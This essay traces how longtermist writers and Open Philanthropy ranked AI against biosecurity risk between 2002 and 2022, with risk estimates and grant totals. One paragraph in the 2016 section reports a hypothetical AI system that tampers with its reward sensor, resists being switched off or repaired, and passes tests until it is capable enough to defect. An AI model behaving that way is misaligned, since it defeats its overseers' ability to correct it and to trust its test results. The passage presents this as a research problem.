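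In 2002 Bostrom listed ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and an engineered biological agent fifth. AI was therefore already one place ahead of engineered pandemics, on a list that left out futures in which AI keeps people alive but powerless.

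### What AI adds to the future

Zabel compared AI and biosecurity directly, for an audience that knew AI better. Zabel thought biological catastrophe seemed like the "smaller risk" to the far future and that preventing it had fewer upsides. Aligned AI could greatly increase human capabilities and wellbeing, but in biosecurity "the best outcome is just nothing", meaning no attacks happen and society carries on.

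AI work can be valuable even if it doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, whereas the value of biosecurity work comes entirely from the risk it removes. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and some piece of work would leave that chance unchanged but make the future 1% better if things go well. The gain is 1% of 90%, or 0.9% of the value of a good future, which is as much as would be gained by cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.1%.

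Rees partly agreed. He said a powerful computer under human control could help people deal with the misuse of biotechnology, if it arrived before one that went rogue. But large stakes don't guarantee that early work can influence the outcome. Hanson expected people to know more about the AI problem later, and pointed out that resources spent now can't be used then. The premise that early work can influence the outcome depended on more guesswork than the other three, because longtermists had to foresee both what advanced AI would be like and how to improve it.

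### The case for biology

People who put biological risk first could point to past events. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used biological weapons or may have done so, and at least one state had a weapons programme in most years of the century. AI experts, by contrast, disagreed about when the danger might arrive. In Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, an interview from about 2015, Rees said some expected human-level AI before the middle of the century while others thought it very remote.

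But most of the events in this record were small. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that lists 24 biological crimes and 42 incidents of bioterrorism over several decades. The crimes killed one person, and the only terrorist incident that killed anyone was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five. Zabel conceded that large deliberate attacks have no strong precedent. Biology had a much stronger record of causing harm than AI did, but there was no precedent for either causing human extinction.

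So Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to estimate the risk indirectly, and they did it in three ways:

| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| The 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extrapolation from past terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The survey's lower figure is for natural pandemics and its upper one is for engineered pandemics. For pathogen research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie start from a 0.016% to 0.8% chance per year that such work causes a pandemic, then assume that one in 10,000 of those pandemics becomes an existential catastrophe, a number they call somewhat arbitrary. The resulting 0.008% is a risk per century, but Aird's database lists it as a risk per year, which makes the danger look a hundred times greater.

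The extrapolation relies on a pattern in past attacks, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely. The chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is then 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 0.000014. With one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size causes extinction, the extinction risk from terrorism is 0.00014% a year. A similar calculation for war gives 0.00005%.

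The costs come from a simple formula:

cost per year of life = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

Here *C* is the money spent, *N* the expected number of catastrophes in a century, *L* the years of life that each would destroy and *R* the fraction of the risk that the money removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie imagine spending $250 billion on health systems over a century and suppose this removes 1% of the extinction risk. They round *L* to 10¹⁶. For a risk of 0.014%, the cost per year of life saved is $250 billion divided by (0.00014 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or about $18. Preventing disasters that kill tens of thousands of people costs at least $250,000 per year of life saved, more than 150 times the highest estimate for reducing extinction risk.

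Most of that advantage depends on counting future generations. With a 5% discount rate, the survey figures still give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of healthy life, below the $100,000 that rich countries commonly accept. The other two methods give $190,000 to $16 million.

The paper is a strong argument for moving biosecurity money towards the worst cases, but it doesn't compare biology with AI. By the same test as for Cotra's figures, the survey's medians imply that a dollar is better spent on biology only if it would remove more than 2.5 times as large a fraction of the biological risk as it would of the AI risk. If the biological risk is 0.014%, the multiple is about 360.

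Doubt about AI forecasts is also not enough reason to put biological risk first. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty about a very low risk estimate should not reassure us, because the true risk could be much further above the estimate than below it. The same reasoning applies to AI. Someone who gives equal weight to a 10% chance of AI catastrophe and to no chance should act on a 5% chance, which is still higher than the survey's 2% for engineered pandemics.

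Zabel made a better case for joining biosecurity, which held even if AI was the greater risk. Few effective altruists worked in the field, and established experts concentrated on smaller outbreaks. Until shortly before the talk, discussing events with more than a million deaths had been "kind of taboo". Zabel thought newcomers could make progress by gathering and analysing information, without rare flashes of insight. Like Cotra eight years later, Zabel ranked AI as the larger risk while recruiting for biosecurity.

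### Sandberg and Rees

The clearest dissent came from inside the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg praised 80,000 Hours' list of world problems and then gave his own. The post is undated but most likely from 2017. It can't be earlier than February 2017, because it discusses a post that Hanson published that month. Stafforini (2017), in *The most important questions and problems*, links to it from a list first published that August, but he revised the list as late as 2024 and may have added the link later.

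Among existential risks, Sandberg ranked nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third "for humanity". He thought nuclear war was urgent because its probability seemed to dominate the other current risks, since the danger persists as long as the weapons do. He thought there was still some time to find solutions for biotechnology before the Collingridge dilemma set in. The dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to control once they are plain. He added that AI might still come first for groups like his own, which could do something about its neglect while they worked out how much priority it deserved.

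Sandberg was judging what to work on, partly by how soon each danger might strike, so we can't infer which risk he thought most likely to end humanity. He had not dismissed AI, either. In an earlier post, *Don't be evil and make things better*, he explained why he had signed an open letter on beneficial AI and called the control of very smart systems a hard problem that people should start on early. Still, Sandberg was a leading researcher on existential risk, and in about 2017 he put biology above AI as a priority for humanity, as we would expect from the usual account.

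Rees argued more strongly for putting biological risk first. He told Scientific American that "bioerror and bioterror" ranked highest on his personal risk register for the next 10 to 20 years. In 2018 he told the Future of Life Institute that people should worry "far more about bio threats than about AI". He feared that regulations on dangerous research would be as hard to enforce worldwide as drug laws, and that one person with a grievance against humanity might be enough to cause a disaster.

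But Rees was not ranking causes of extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite him as giving humanity about a 50% chance of going extinct, but according to Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, his 2003 book gave *civilisation* a 50-50 chance of surviving the century. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, Rees called it "most unlikely" that the species would be wiped out, and expected severe setbacks. His best-known wager was about a smaller disaster. According to Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, he bet the psychologist Steven Pinker in 2017 that a biological attack or accident starting by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties.

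Rees still considered biological threats and the collapse of networks more dangerous than AI in the near future when he was interviewed on the podcast Keen On America after the 2024 Nobel prizes.

### How much agreement there was

These people disagreed less than their rankings suggest, because they ranked different things:

| | Date | What they compared | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2002 | Probability of sudden extinction | AI one place above engineered biology |
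| Armstrong | 2014 | Capacity to kill everyone | AI above epidemics |
| Altman | 2015 | Threat to humanity's existence | AI above an engineered virus |
| Rees | about 2015 and 2018 | Danger over the next decades | Biology above AI |
| Zabel | 2017 | Risk to the far future | AI above biology |
| Sandberg | about 2017 | Priority for humanity now | Biology above AI |

Everyone who compared the risks by extinction or effects on the far future put AI higher. Both people who put biology higher were thinking about nearer dangers. So by longtermists' own standard, AI usually ranked higher before 2020, and Ord's estimates fit this pattern. Hanson doubted the value of early work on AI but didn't put biology above it, so he belongs on neither side.

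This still wasn't a consensus. Bostrom, Armstrong, Sandberg and Ord were all colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, and even among them, Sandberg ranked the priorities differently. But the view that AI came first also had support outside the institute. The career adviser 80,000 Hours rated AI highest of its focus areas in 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

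If attention did move from biology to AI, it may have done so by 2018. In the 2018 interview, Conn recalled that the Future of Life Institute had been "very concerned about biotechnology" three years earlier, and said she now heard less about it. She could not tell whether the threat had changed or she had become more focused on AI.

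## Open Philanthropy's stated priorities, 2014 to 2019

Open Philanthropy put biosecurity ahead of AI in 2014 and 2015, then gave AI more of its leaders' time from 2016. It explained these decisions publicly at the time, so there is little need to rely on later recollections.

Like Cotra, a funder can think AI is the larger danger and still start with biosecurity, so the reasons for a ranking matter as much as the ranking itself.

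### Berger's list in 2014

In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014), Alexander Berger listed the risks he thought most worth working on, in the order he would pick them if he had to choose that day. Biosecurity came first, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming) second, and AI third.

Berger judged each risk by its importance, crowdedness (how much others were already doing) and tractability, also known as scale, neglectedness and solvability. He looked for catastrophes that could damage humanity's prospects over the very long term, which is close to a longtermist standard, though he also counted a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards. He guessed that each of the three risks might have a 1% or greater chance of doing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years. He gave no separate figures, so he can't have ranked them by probability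 alone.

Biosecurity did well because it combined likely, present-day threats with more speculative future ones. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation active in the field, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. A new foundation might influence how the government spent its much larger budget.

This first-place ranking is weaker evidence about engineered pandemics than it looks, because Berger thought natural pandemics, especially flu, were probably the greatest current threat. He thought new biotechnology could bring greater risks later. Yet in the same post he concluded that natural risks in general were less worrying than human-made ones, partly because humanity has survived natural risks for so long, an argument Ord also made later. So flu made biosecurity a credible cause in the short term, but biosecurity's importance for the distant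 future depended more on engineered pathogens.

Berger had looked into AI less than biosecurity or geoengineering. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen credible researchers publish a rigorous case for their lack of concern. He thought it could be valuable to fund such an assessment, even if it showed that they were right. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other two causes, and he wasn't confident that it deserved third place.

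Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, added a note to Berger's post in which he rated AI as more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He thought the stakes could justify the work even if it had little chance of making a difference. He wanted to know whether so few people worked on the problem because they had good reason to think it could wait, or because they had neglected it. He guessed that they had neglected it, and if so he hoped to make AI a priority, though he did not say that it should come before biosecurity.

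### The 2015 spreadsheet

In early 2015 Open Philanthropy set itself the goal of getting close to one "big bet" on a global catastrophic risk within six months, meaning a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire. Its highest priority was to hire someone for biosecurity. It also published a spreadsheet that gave each cause a priority number and a set of informal ratings:

| | Biosecurity | AI |
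|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1 | 2 |
| Overall level of risk | High | High |
| Opportunities to reduce the risk | Relatively strong | Highly uncertain |
| Need for a full-time specialist | Very high | Low |
| Worst scenario | Synthetic pandemic, possibly designed to kill as many as possible | Extremely powerful AI agent with misaligned values |
| Likelihood of that scenario within 100 years | Highly uncertain but quite plausible | Highly uncertain but plausible |
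| Goal | Hire a specialist | Monitor the cause; unsure how crowded it is |

The overall risk ratings are the same. The worst pandemic is rated "quite plausible" and the worst AI scenario only "plausible", which may put pandemics slightly ahead, but the ratings are too imprecise to support a strong conclusion. The clearest differences are in the opportunities and the need for staff.

Other rows confirm that the priority numbers did not rank risks by danger. Open Philanthropy gave geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids, the same priority as AI, although it rated their risk medium-low. It rated the risk from nuclear weapons medium-high but gave them a lower priority, 3, because few suitable opportunities remained.

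In the accompanying post, Open Philanthropy called biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", measured by the probability of a massive disruption to civilisation. Massive disruption is a lower threshold than extinction, and pandemics tend to rank higher when the threshold is lower, as they did in the 2008 survey. Even so, Open Philanthropy did not commit to ranking biosecurity above AI.

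The main argument for a biosecurity specialist was that the field was complicated. A funder could work through national or local governments, international bodies, charities or companies. Some preparations would help against both natural outbreaks and the later misuse of synthetic biology, but someone had to ensure that the short-term work did not displace the long-term aim. The "low" in AI's column reflected the small size of the field, which had so few researchers and organisations to fund that a specialist might have had little to do.

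### The Future of Life Institute conference and Musk's gift

Karnofsky was once sceptical of AI risk, and he describes in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* how his view changed. When he came across the argument in 2007, he thought the subject deserved more attention. But hardly any computer scientists endorsed the argument, and he took this as a sign that they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish.

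In 2012 he wrote a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group that had done most to promote the argument. His best guess at the missing objection was that future AI would consist of "tools", which people consult, rather than "agents", which pursue their own goals. If the experts had this or another good answer to the argument, a foundation had little reason to get involved.

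Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, and seemed to have no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it drew a lot of praise, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools and agents.

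The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation to wait for the conference, and sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to represent it. Open Philanthropy concluded from the open letter that followed that a wide variety of experts saw both real risks and great benefits in AI, and thought useful preparatory research could start.

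Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. It mattered more to him that no strong hidden objections came up at the conference. It was reasonable to infer that there probably were none. But the evidence was limited, because researchers who thought the subject silly were less likely to travel to Puerto Rico to discuss it.

After the conference, Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on the problem. By Berger's criteria, the conference strengthened the case for AI on importance and tractability, but Musk's gift weakened it on crowdedness. Open Philanthropy now called the cause "highly important and worthy of investment" but could not tell how much room was left for another funder. Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced other donors, making the cause less promising. Musk's gift helps explain why AI had only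 priority 2 that spring.

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute used Musk's money for a research grants programme, and Open Philanthropy spent a large part of the year investigating whether to add funding. It decided that the case for more funding was strong and recommended a grant of about $1.2 million. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), published that September, reported that Open Philanthropy had since raised the priority of AI.

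According to the update, the field was growing so quickly that it might need a full-time specialist after all, and a contractor, Daniel Dewey, had begun to study it in more depth. GiveWell was still searching for a biosecurity specialist and regretted not spending some of its time on the AI grant on that search instead. For the next six months the two causes were joint top priorities.

Open Philanthropy also revised the spreadsheet. It replaced the numbers for both causes with their hiring status, which was a job search for biosecurity and a trial hire for AI. AI's need for a specialist rose from low to medium. Open Philanthropy still described AI's opportunities as "highly uncertain", but it now saw credible ones that were difficult to evaluate. Overall risk stayed at "high" for both causes.

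The new version rated causes separately for two sizes of catastrophe, one on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths and one more extreme. Only AI and biosecurity were rated high for the more extreme size, while nuclear weapons were rated high for the smaller size and medium for the larger. The two sizes come from GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), which explains that a major reason for the work was the danger that a severe enough catastrophe would set civilisation on a worse path or end it. Open Philanthropy therefore rated AI and biosecurity equally in September 2015 on the measure closest to longtermist concerns.

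### The larger bet of 2016

The tie ended in April 2016, when Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI would be a major priority for the year. Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, another senior staff member, would give it significant time. Biosecurity was finally getting its full-time officer. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants but set no such target for AI.

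Soon afterwards Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called AI a larger bet than Open Philanthropy's other focus areas in senior staff time, though not necessarily in money. Staff time was the scarcer resource, so the choice is strong evidence of what the organisation valued, but someone who looked only at its planned grants in 2016 would have ranked biosecurity first.

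Karnofsky's case started from "transformative AI", his term for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of developing it within 20 years at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in this estimate and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

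He based the 10% more on his own analysis and many undocumented conversations than on surveys, whose answers he thought were mostly off the cuff. He admitted that this made the number hard for outsiders to check. In the survey he considered most useful, respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority.

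The 10% is the chance that the technology arrives, so it can't be compared with Ord's 10% for an AI catastrophe. Karnofsky expected the consequences of AI to be good on the whole. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, given that people would take precautions, but that the stakes might still make the risk very important. He also counted misuse as a risk, such as terrorists or authoritarian rulers using AI to develop another powerful technology. His category of AI risk was therefore broader than loss of control and could include engineered pathogens.

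A technology with a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter has greater expected importance than a cause that certainly matters only if its stakes are more than ten times as large. Karnofsky thought AI easily met this condition when compared with Open Philanthropy's work on US policy, which included criminal justice reform. He did not make the same comparison with biosecurity, where the stakes could also include the end of civilisation.

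The closest he came was to say that he could think of no other development as likely to be comparably transformative in a similar period, with such a large difference between the best and worst outcomes. That standard favours AI because, as Zabel said a year later, success in biosecurity only means that nothing happens.

Few other funders were supporting work on the risk from AI. By 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. The organisations working on the risk were small, and their staff had fairly little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Karnofsky thought a foundation could help fill this gap by supporting technical research in universities and bringing new people into the field.

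Holden Karnofsky's greatest doubt had always been whether anyone could do useful work on AI risk so early. He used to think AI methods would change so much that early research would be irrelevant by the time it mattered. This argument is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and researchers had also described problems to him that they could work on immediately.

One of these involves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. A program that plays Atari games, for instance, receives the score as its reward. A more capable system with access to the outside world could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward so that it always showed the maximum, and then stop people from switching it off or repairing it. The system could pass every test and fail later in use, because it might do this only once it was capable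 enough to discover how. Researchers in 2016 could already look for designs without this flaw.

Before Karnofsky committed himself, he and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did had not thought about the subject for long. The answers suggest that the field had no settled objection to the work, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the risk was.

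Few good AI grants were ready to make, and Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could spend. This would normally have counted heavily against AI, but Karnofsky decided that the organization's leaders should spend time on it anyway so that they could find better grants in later years. He also listed reasons he might be wrong, including that catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent and that his circle might have become an echo chamber.

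### The annual plans from 2017 to 2019

Open Philanthropy had promised to reconsider this use of staff time after about a year. In March 2017, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* announced the decision to continue it. Dewey would stay on AI full-time, and Beckstead, Helen Toner and Karnofsky would each spend part of their time on it. The year before, Karnofsky had expected this to seriously set back other work, but he now reported that no top priority had suffered. Biosecurity had received more grant money than AI in 2016, so which of the two ranked higher that year still depended on whether one counted dollars or senior staff.

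Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, also mentioned that a lot of senior staff time was going into the field. The following year's report, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, showed more grant money going to AI than to pandemics as well, mostly because of a single award to OpenAI. Karnofsky announced no change in the order of the causes, but wrote that he tentatively expected large allocations to long-termist work, which included both.

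Biosecurity remained a major programme with a longtermist purpose. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update* (2018), Zabel reported spending about half of the working week on it and concentrating on biological risks that could derail or destroy civilisation in the long term. In April 2019, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky described the programme as largely in transition until a new officer arrived. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-author of the 2017 paper on cost-effective biosecurity, joined as that officer the same month, but Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the transition lasted for most of the year.

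A gap between two officers is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy thought less of a cause, and its research plans are more informative. In 2019 it began to examine the debatable beliefs that most affected its choice of causes. Karnofsky's example was that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036, which is 20 years after 2016, so this was the claim behind the larger bet. The team started with several questions about AI and narrowed its work to whether there was a strong case for transformative AI within the next couple of decades.

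This choice shows how much depended on AI, but also that Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own reasoning. Three years after the bet, it was still writing up the evidence for the premise. Even so, none of these plans moved biosecurity back above AI.

### What changed between 2014 and 2016

Open Philanthropy raised the priority of AI between early 2015 and that September, mainly because it came to think its money and staff could do more in that area. It rated both AI and biosecurity risks high at the start and end of that period. In between, it found AI grants worth making, decided that Musk's funding had left room for other funders, and came to think that a specialist would have enough to do. It did not lower its opinion of biosecurity, and later hired an officer and made large grants in that field.

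But the assessed risk probably rose too. "High" was the top rating, so the spreadsheet could not show an increase in a risk that already had it. In his account of how his views changed, Karnofsky says that during 2015 he significantly revised how soon to expect transformative AI. An earlier date makes the danger more pressing and present-day research more likely to be relevant, so his 10% estimate supported both halves of the case. Confidence in the danger had also grown before that. In 2014 Berger counted AI among the most dangerous risks but was inclined to defer to the many researchers who were not worried. By early 2015 the organisation rated the risk from AI as high as that from pandemics.

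Some of the shift may also reflect whose judgement Open Philanthropy relied on. Karnofsky was already more optimistic about AI work than Berger in June 2014. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that Open Philanthropy deliberately gives its leaders' personal views major weight, and that his own change of mind was a major factor in its decision to work on AI. Berger might have chosen differently with the same evidence, since his priorities in 2015 and 2016 were mainly in US policy.

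Karnofsky changed his mind about AI partly because he had come to trust the effective altruism community more. One reason for this trust was that the community had noticed AI risk early, and he now treated its enthusiasm for a cause as a sign that the cause was promising. 80,000 Hours also ranked AI first in 2016, but it belongs to the same community, so we can't count its ranking and Open Philanthropy's as two independent judgements.

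## Grants and staff in the two fields before and after 2020

Funding is the strongest evidence for the claim that AI overtook biosecurity. Longtermist funders gave the two fields almost the same amount in the three years to the end of 2019, and gave more to AI afterwards. However, AI already had more than four times as many workers as biosecurity in 2019.

### Open Philanthropy's grants up to mid-2017

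Open Philanthropy publishes the month, amount and focus area of each of its grants. In August 2017, the GitHub user riceissa (2017) posted a copy of the list. Its entries add up to these totals, in millions of dollars. The last two columns leave out each field's largest grant in the period.

| | AI | Biosecurity | AI without largest | Biosecurity without largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
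| 2016 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| January to July 2017 | 36.0 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |

AI received more grant money than biosecurity in every period, but a few grants account for most of its lead. In 2015 each field received one grant. The Future of Life Institute received $1.2 million for AI, and the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which proposes reforms to American biodefence policy, received $300,000.

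In 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, received $5.6 million, which was 85% of the AI money. The largest biosecurity grant that year was $2.7 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Excluding those two grants, biosecurity received more than twice as much as AI.

Karnofsky's review of 2016 put biosecurity ahead of AI for that year even with every grant included, whereas riceissa's list puts AI ahead. They probably differ because of another grant to the Johns Hopkins centre, for $16 million, which the list dates to January 2017. If it belongs to 2016, biosecurity's total for that year rises to $21.3 million, more than three times AI's.

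By far the largest award of 2017 was $30 million to OpenAI. It made up 83% of the AI money in the first seven months, and the Johns Hopkins grant made up 76% of the biosecurity money. Without those two grants, AI received less than a million dollars more than biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy had few groups to support in either field. Over the whole period, riceissa's list has 11 recipients in AI and 10 in biosecurity, some of which received very small sums. Genspace, a community biology laboratory in New York, received $15,000. With so few recipients, one institution ready for a large grant could change which field received more money that year.

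### Todd's estimate for 2019

In early 2020 Benjamin Todd estimated how effective altruists had divided their money and labour among causes in 2019. Because Open Philanthropy's grants are uneven and often cover three years or more, he averaged them over 2017 to 2019 and made minor adjustments. He then guessed that other donors gave about $30 million a year to longtermist causes and the movement's own organisations, and split this among the causes based on his impressions.

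To estimate the labour going to each problem, Todd used the 2019 survey of effective altruists, which asked people what problems they were working on. Respondents could name several, so Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. Todd then applied the shares for the most engaged respondents to an estimated total of about 2,300 people, and valued each person's work at $100,000 a year.

| | AI | Biosecurity |
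|---|---|---|
| Funding per year | $40 million | $41 million |
| Highly engaged people | 430 | 96 |
| Value of their labour | $43 million | $10 million |
| Funding and labour together | $83 million | $51 million |

By Todd's estimate, AI and biosecurity each received about 10% of effective altruism's funding, with biosecurity $1 million ahead. Todd calls all the figures extremely rough, so that difference isn't meaningful. Global health received 44%, and Todd remarked that it didn't seem fair to say that AI dominated the movement.

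The labour figures are less balanced, with 18% of highly engaged people working on AI and 4% on biosecurity. Todd later corrected the description of the 2,300 people to say that they came from the two most engaged groups, not only the top one. The correction makes the headcounts doubtful but hardly affects the ratio of AI to biosecurity workers, because Todd multiplied both shares by the same total and the two groups had given very similar answers.

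The $100,000 is a guess that Todd thought could be wrong by a factor of ten. One reader proposed $400,000, on the grounds that some people doing this work could have earned and donated far more. At that price, AI's combined total would be $212 million and biosecurity's $79 million. But the order barely depends on the price. If a year of work is worth *w* million dollars, the two fields are equal when

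40 + 430*w* = 41 + 96*w*

which gives a *w* of about 0.003, or $3,000 a year. Anyone who values a year's work above that should conclude that AI received more of the movement's resources in 2019.

Biosecurity had about $430,000 of funding for each highly engaged person working on it, compared with about $93,000 for AI. Todd described biosecurity as heavy on funding and AI as balanced. The movement's priorities therefore looked quite different depending on whether they were judged by grants or by where people worked.

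### Large grants in 2018 and 2019

Todd's averages imply totals of about $120 million for AI and $123 million for biosecurity over the three years. Subtracting the 2017 grants on riceissa's list leaves roughly $84 million for AI and $102 million for biosecurity between August 2017 and December 2019. These are upper limits for Open Philanthropy, since they include some money from other donors. They suggest that after the OpenAI grant, biosecurity received at least as much money as AI for the rest of the decade, even though Open Philanthropy's leaders had given AI more of their time since 2016.

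Another large part of AI's total was a $55 million grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Without this and the OpenAI grant, AI's total falls from $120 million to $35 million. Biosecurity still has $107 million without the $16 million for Johns Hopkins. According to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Johns Hopkins centre in 2019, but excluding that renewal too would bring biosecurity down to AI's level only if the renewal exceeded $72 million.

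Biosecurity had the broader base of grants before 2020, but that doesn't mean Open Philanthropy ranked it above AI. The calculation leaves out the funder's largest decisions, the $85 million it committed to two AI organisations, which show that it took AI seriously. The calculation does show that the order could easily have been different, for instance if the founders of the Georgetown centre had chosen to do something else.

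### What grant totals leave out

The Georgetown grant also shows how hard it is to assign money to years. Karnofsky calls it the largest AI recommendation of 2019, but he had already counted it in Open Philanthropy's review of 2018, which lists it as that year's largest. A table based on the annual reviews would therefore show 2018 as the big year for AI grants, while one based on grant dates would show 2019.

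The grant covered five years, so neither date matches when the centre used the money. Spread evenly, the grant comes to $11 million a year, and only one of those years falls before 2020. Counting only that year lowers AI's total for 2017 to 2019 from about $120 million to $76 million. That figure can't be compared with biosecurity's full $123 million, because biosecurity's multi-year grants would need the same adjustment, but AI had more money concentrated in one late award.

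Labels cause worse mistakes because a grant can have more than one. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave a $2.3 million AI fellowship from May 2019 two labels, one for global catastrophic risks and one for AI. It also gave a grant for preventing biological risks both the broad label and one for its own field. Software that keeps only the broader label will leave both grants out of their fields.

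*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis from 2022, found only three grants labeled as AI in the downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's database, while the website had 107. Later that year, someone who relied on the downloadable file reported that Open Philanthropy had given $1.8 million to AI work so far in 2022, a tenth of what a new rival had given. The true figure for January to June was about $42 million.

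Some grants belong to both fields or neither. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord and Sandberg worked, studied both AI and biological risks. Open Philanthropy lists five awards to it totaling $16.9 million, of which $2.0 million is labeled AI and $0.1 million biosecurity. The other 87% is listed under general catastrophic risk or capacity building, and nobody can divide it between the two causes without knowing what each researcher worked on. More recently, a grant to Global Shield, which lobbies governments about catastrophic risks, appeared on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity list with an AI label.

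Grants also depend on which organisations already exist. Open Philanthropy could give Johns Hopkins $16 million in 2017 because the university had a large centre for health security. AI policy had no equivalent, so Open Philanthropy paid to start one at Georgetown. For the same amount of money, the AI grant may reflect a stronger commitment, because backing a think tank that doesn't exist yet is riskier. It could equally reflect that Open Philanthropy needed to spend the money and had too few good options in AI.

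### Whether biosecurity gained ground from 2020 to 2022

One might have expected the COVID-19 pandemic to move money towards biosecurity. If it did, biosecurity would have clearly led AI in funding for a few years before AI overtook it, and the usual account would be right about funding.

AI funding kept rising during the pandemic. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021 and found an increase of about $9 million a year. The line rises from roughly $40 million in 2019 to $59 million in 2021, in 2020 dollars. The totals vary widely around it, as expected given the OpenAI and Georgetown grants. With only seven totals, a trend this strong would appear about 11% of the time even if there were no underlying growth. Still, to match the line's rise, annual biosecurity funding would have had to be about $20 million higher in 2021 than in 2019.

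In 2022 Open Philanthropy made at least 47 grants for work on AI, totalling $72 million. The largest was $14.5 million for projects on aligning deep learning systems, followed by $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and $10.7 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The remaining grants came to $34 million. The largest grant made up 20% of the year's AI money, down from 83% in the first seven months of 2017, and AI's lead no longer depended on a single grant.

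Nearly all of these grants came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. If Todd's estimate of a tie in 2019 is right, Open Philanthropy's AI funding was pulling ahead of its biosecurity funding well before chatbots became famous.

Biosecurity gained one new funder in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started making grants. In its first months it gave $30 million to biosecurity and $20 million to AI. It made 76 AI grants, ranging from $50,000 for six months of one person's research to $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant.

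For roughly the first half of 2022, Open Philanthropy had posted $42 million of AI grants and $14.4 million of biosecurity grants, a ratio of almost three to one. The biosecurity total included $10 million for recipients to regrant. Adding the Future Fund's money brings the totals to about $62 million for AI and $44 million for biosecurity, and lowers the ratio to 1.4 to one. Open Philanthropy posts many grants late, so its biosecurity figure is probably too low and the true ratios were probably closer to even.

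FTX's collapse that November ended the fund. A major longtermist funder had therefore favoured biosecurity after 2020, but only for a few months, and even with its grants biosecurity remained behind AI in the combined figures. The evidence is weakest for 2020 and 2021. Biosecurity might have led briefly in one of those years if Open Philanthropy made a few unusually large awards, but one such year would not make the usual account true.

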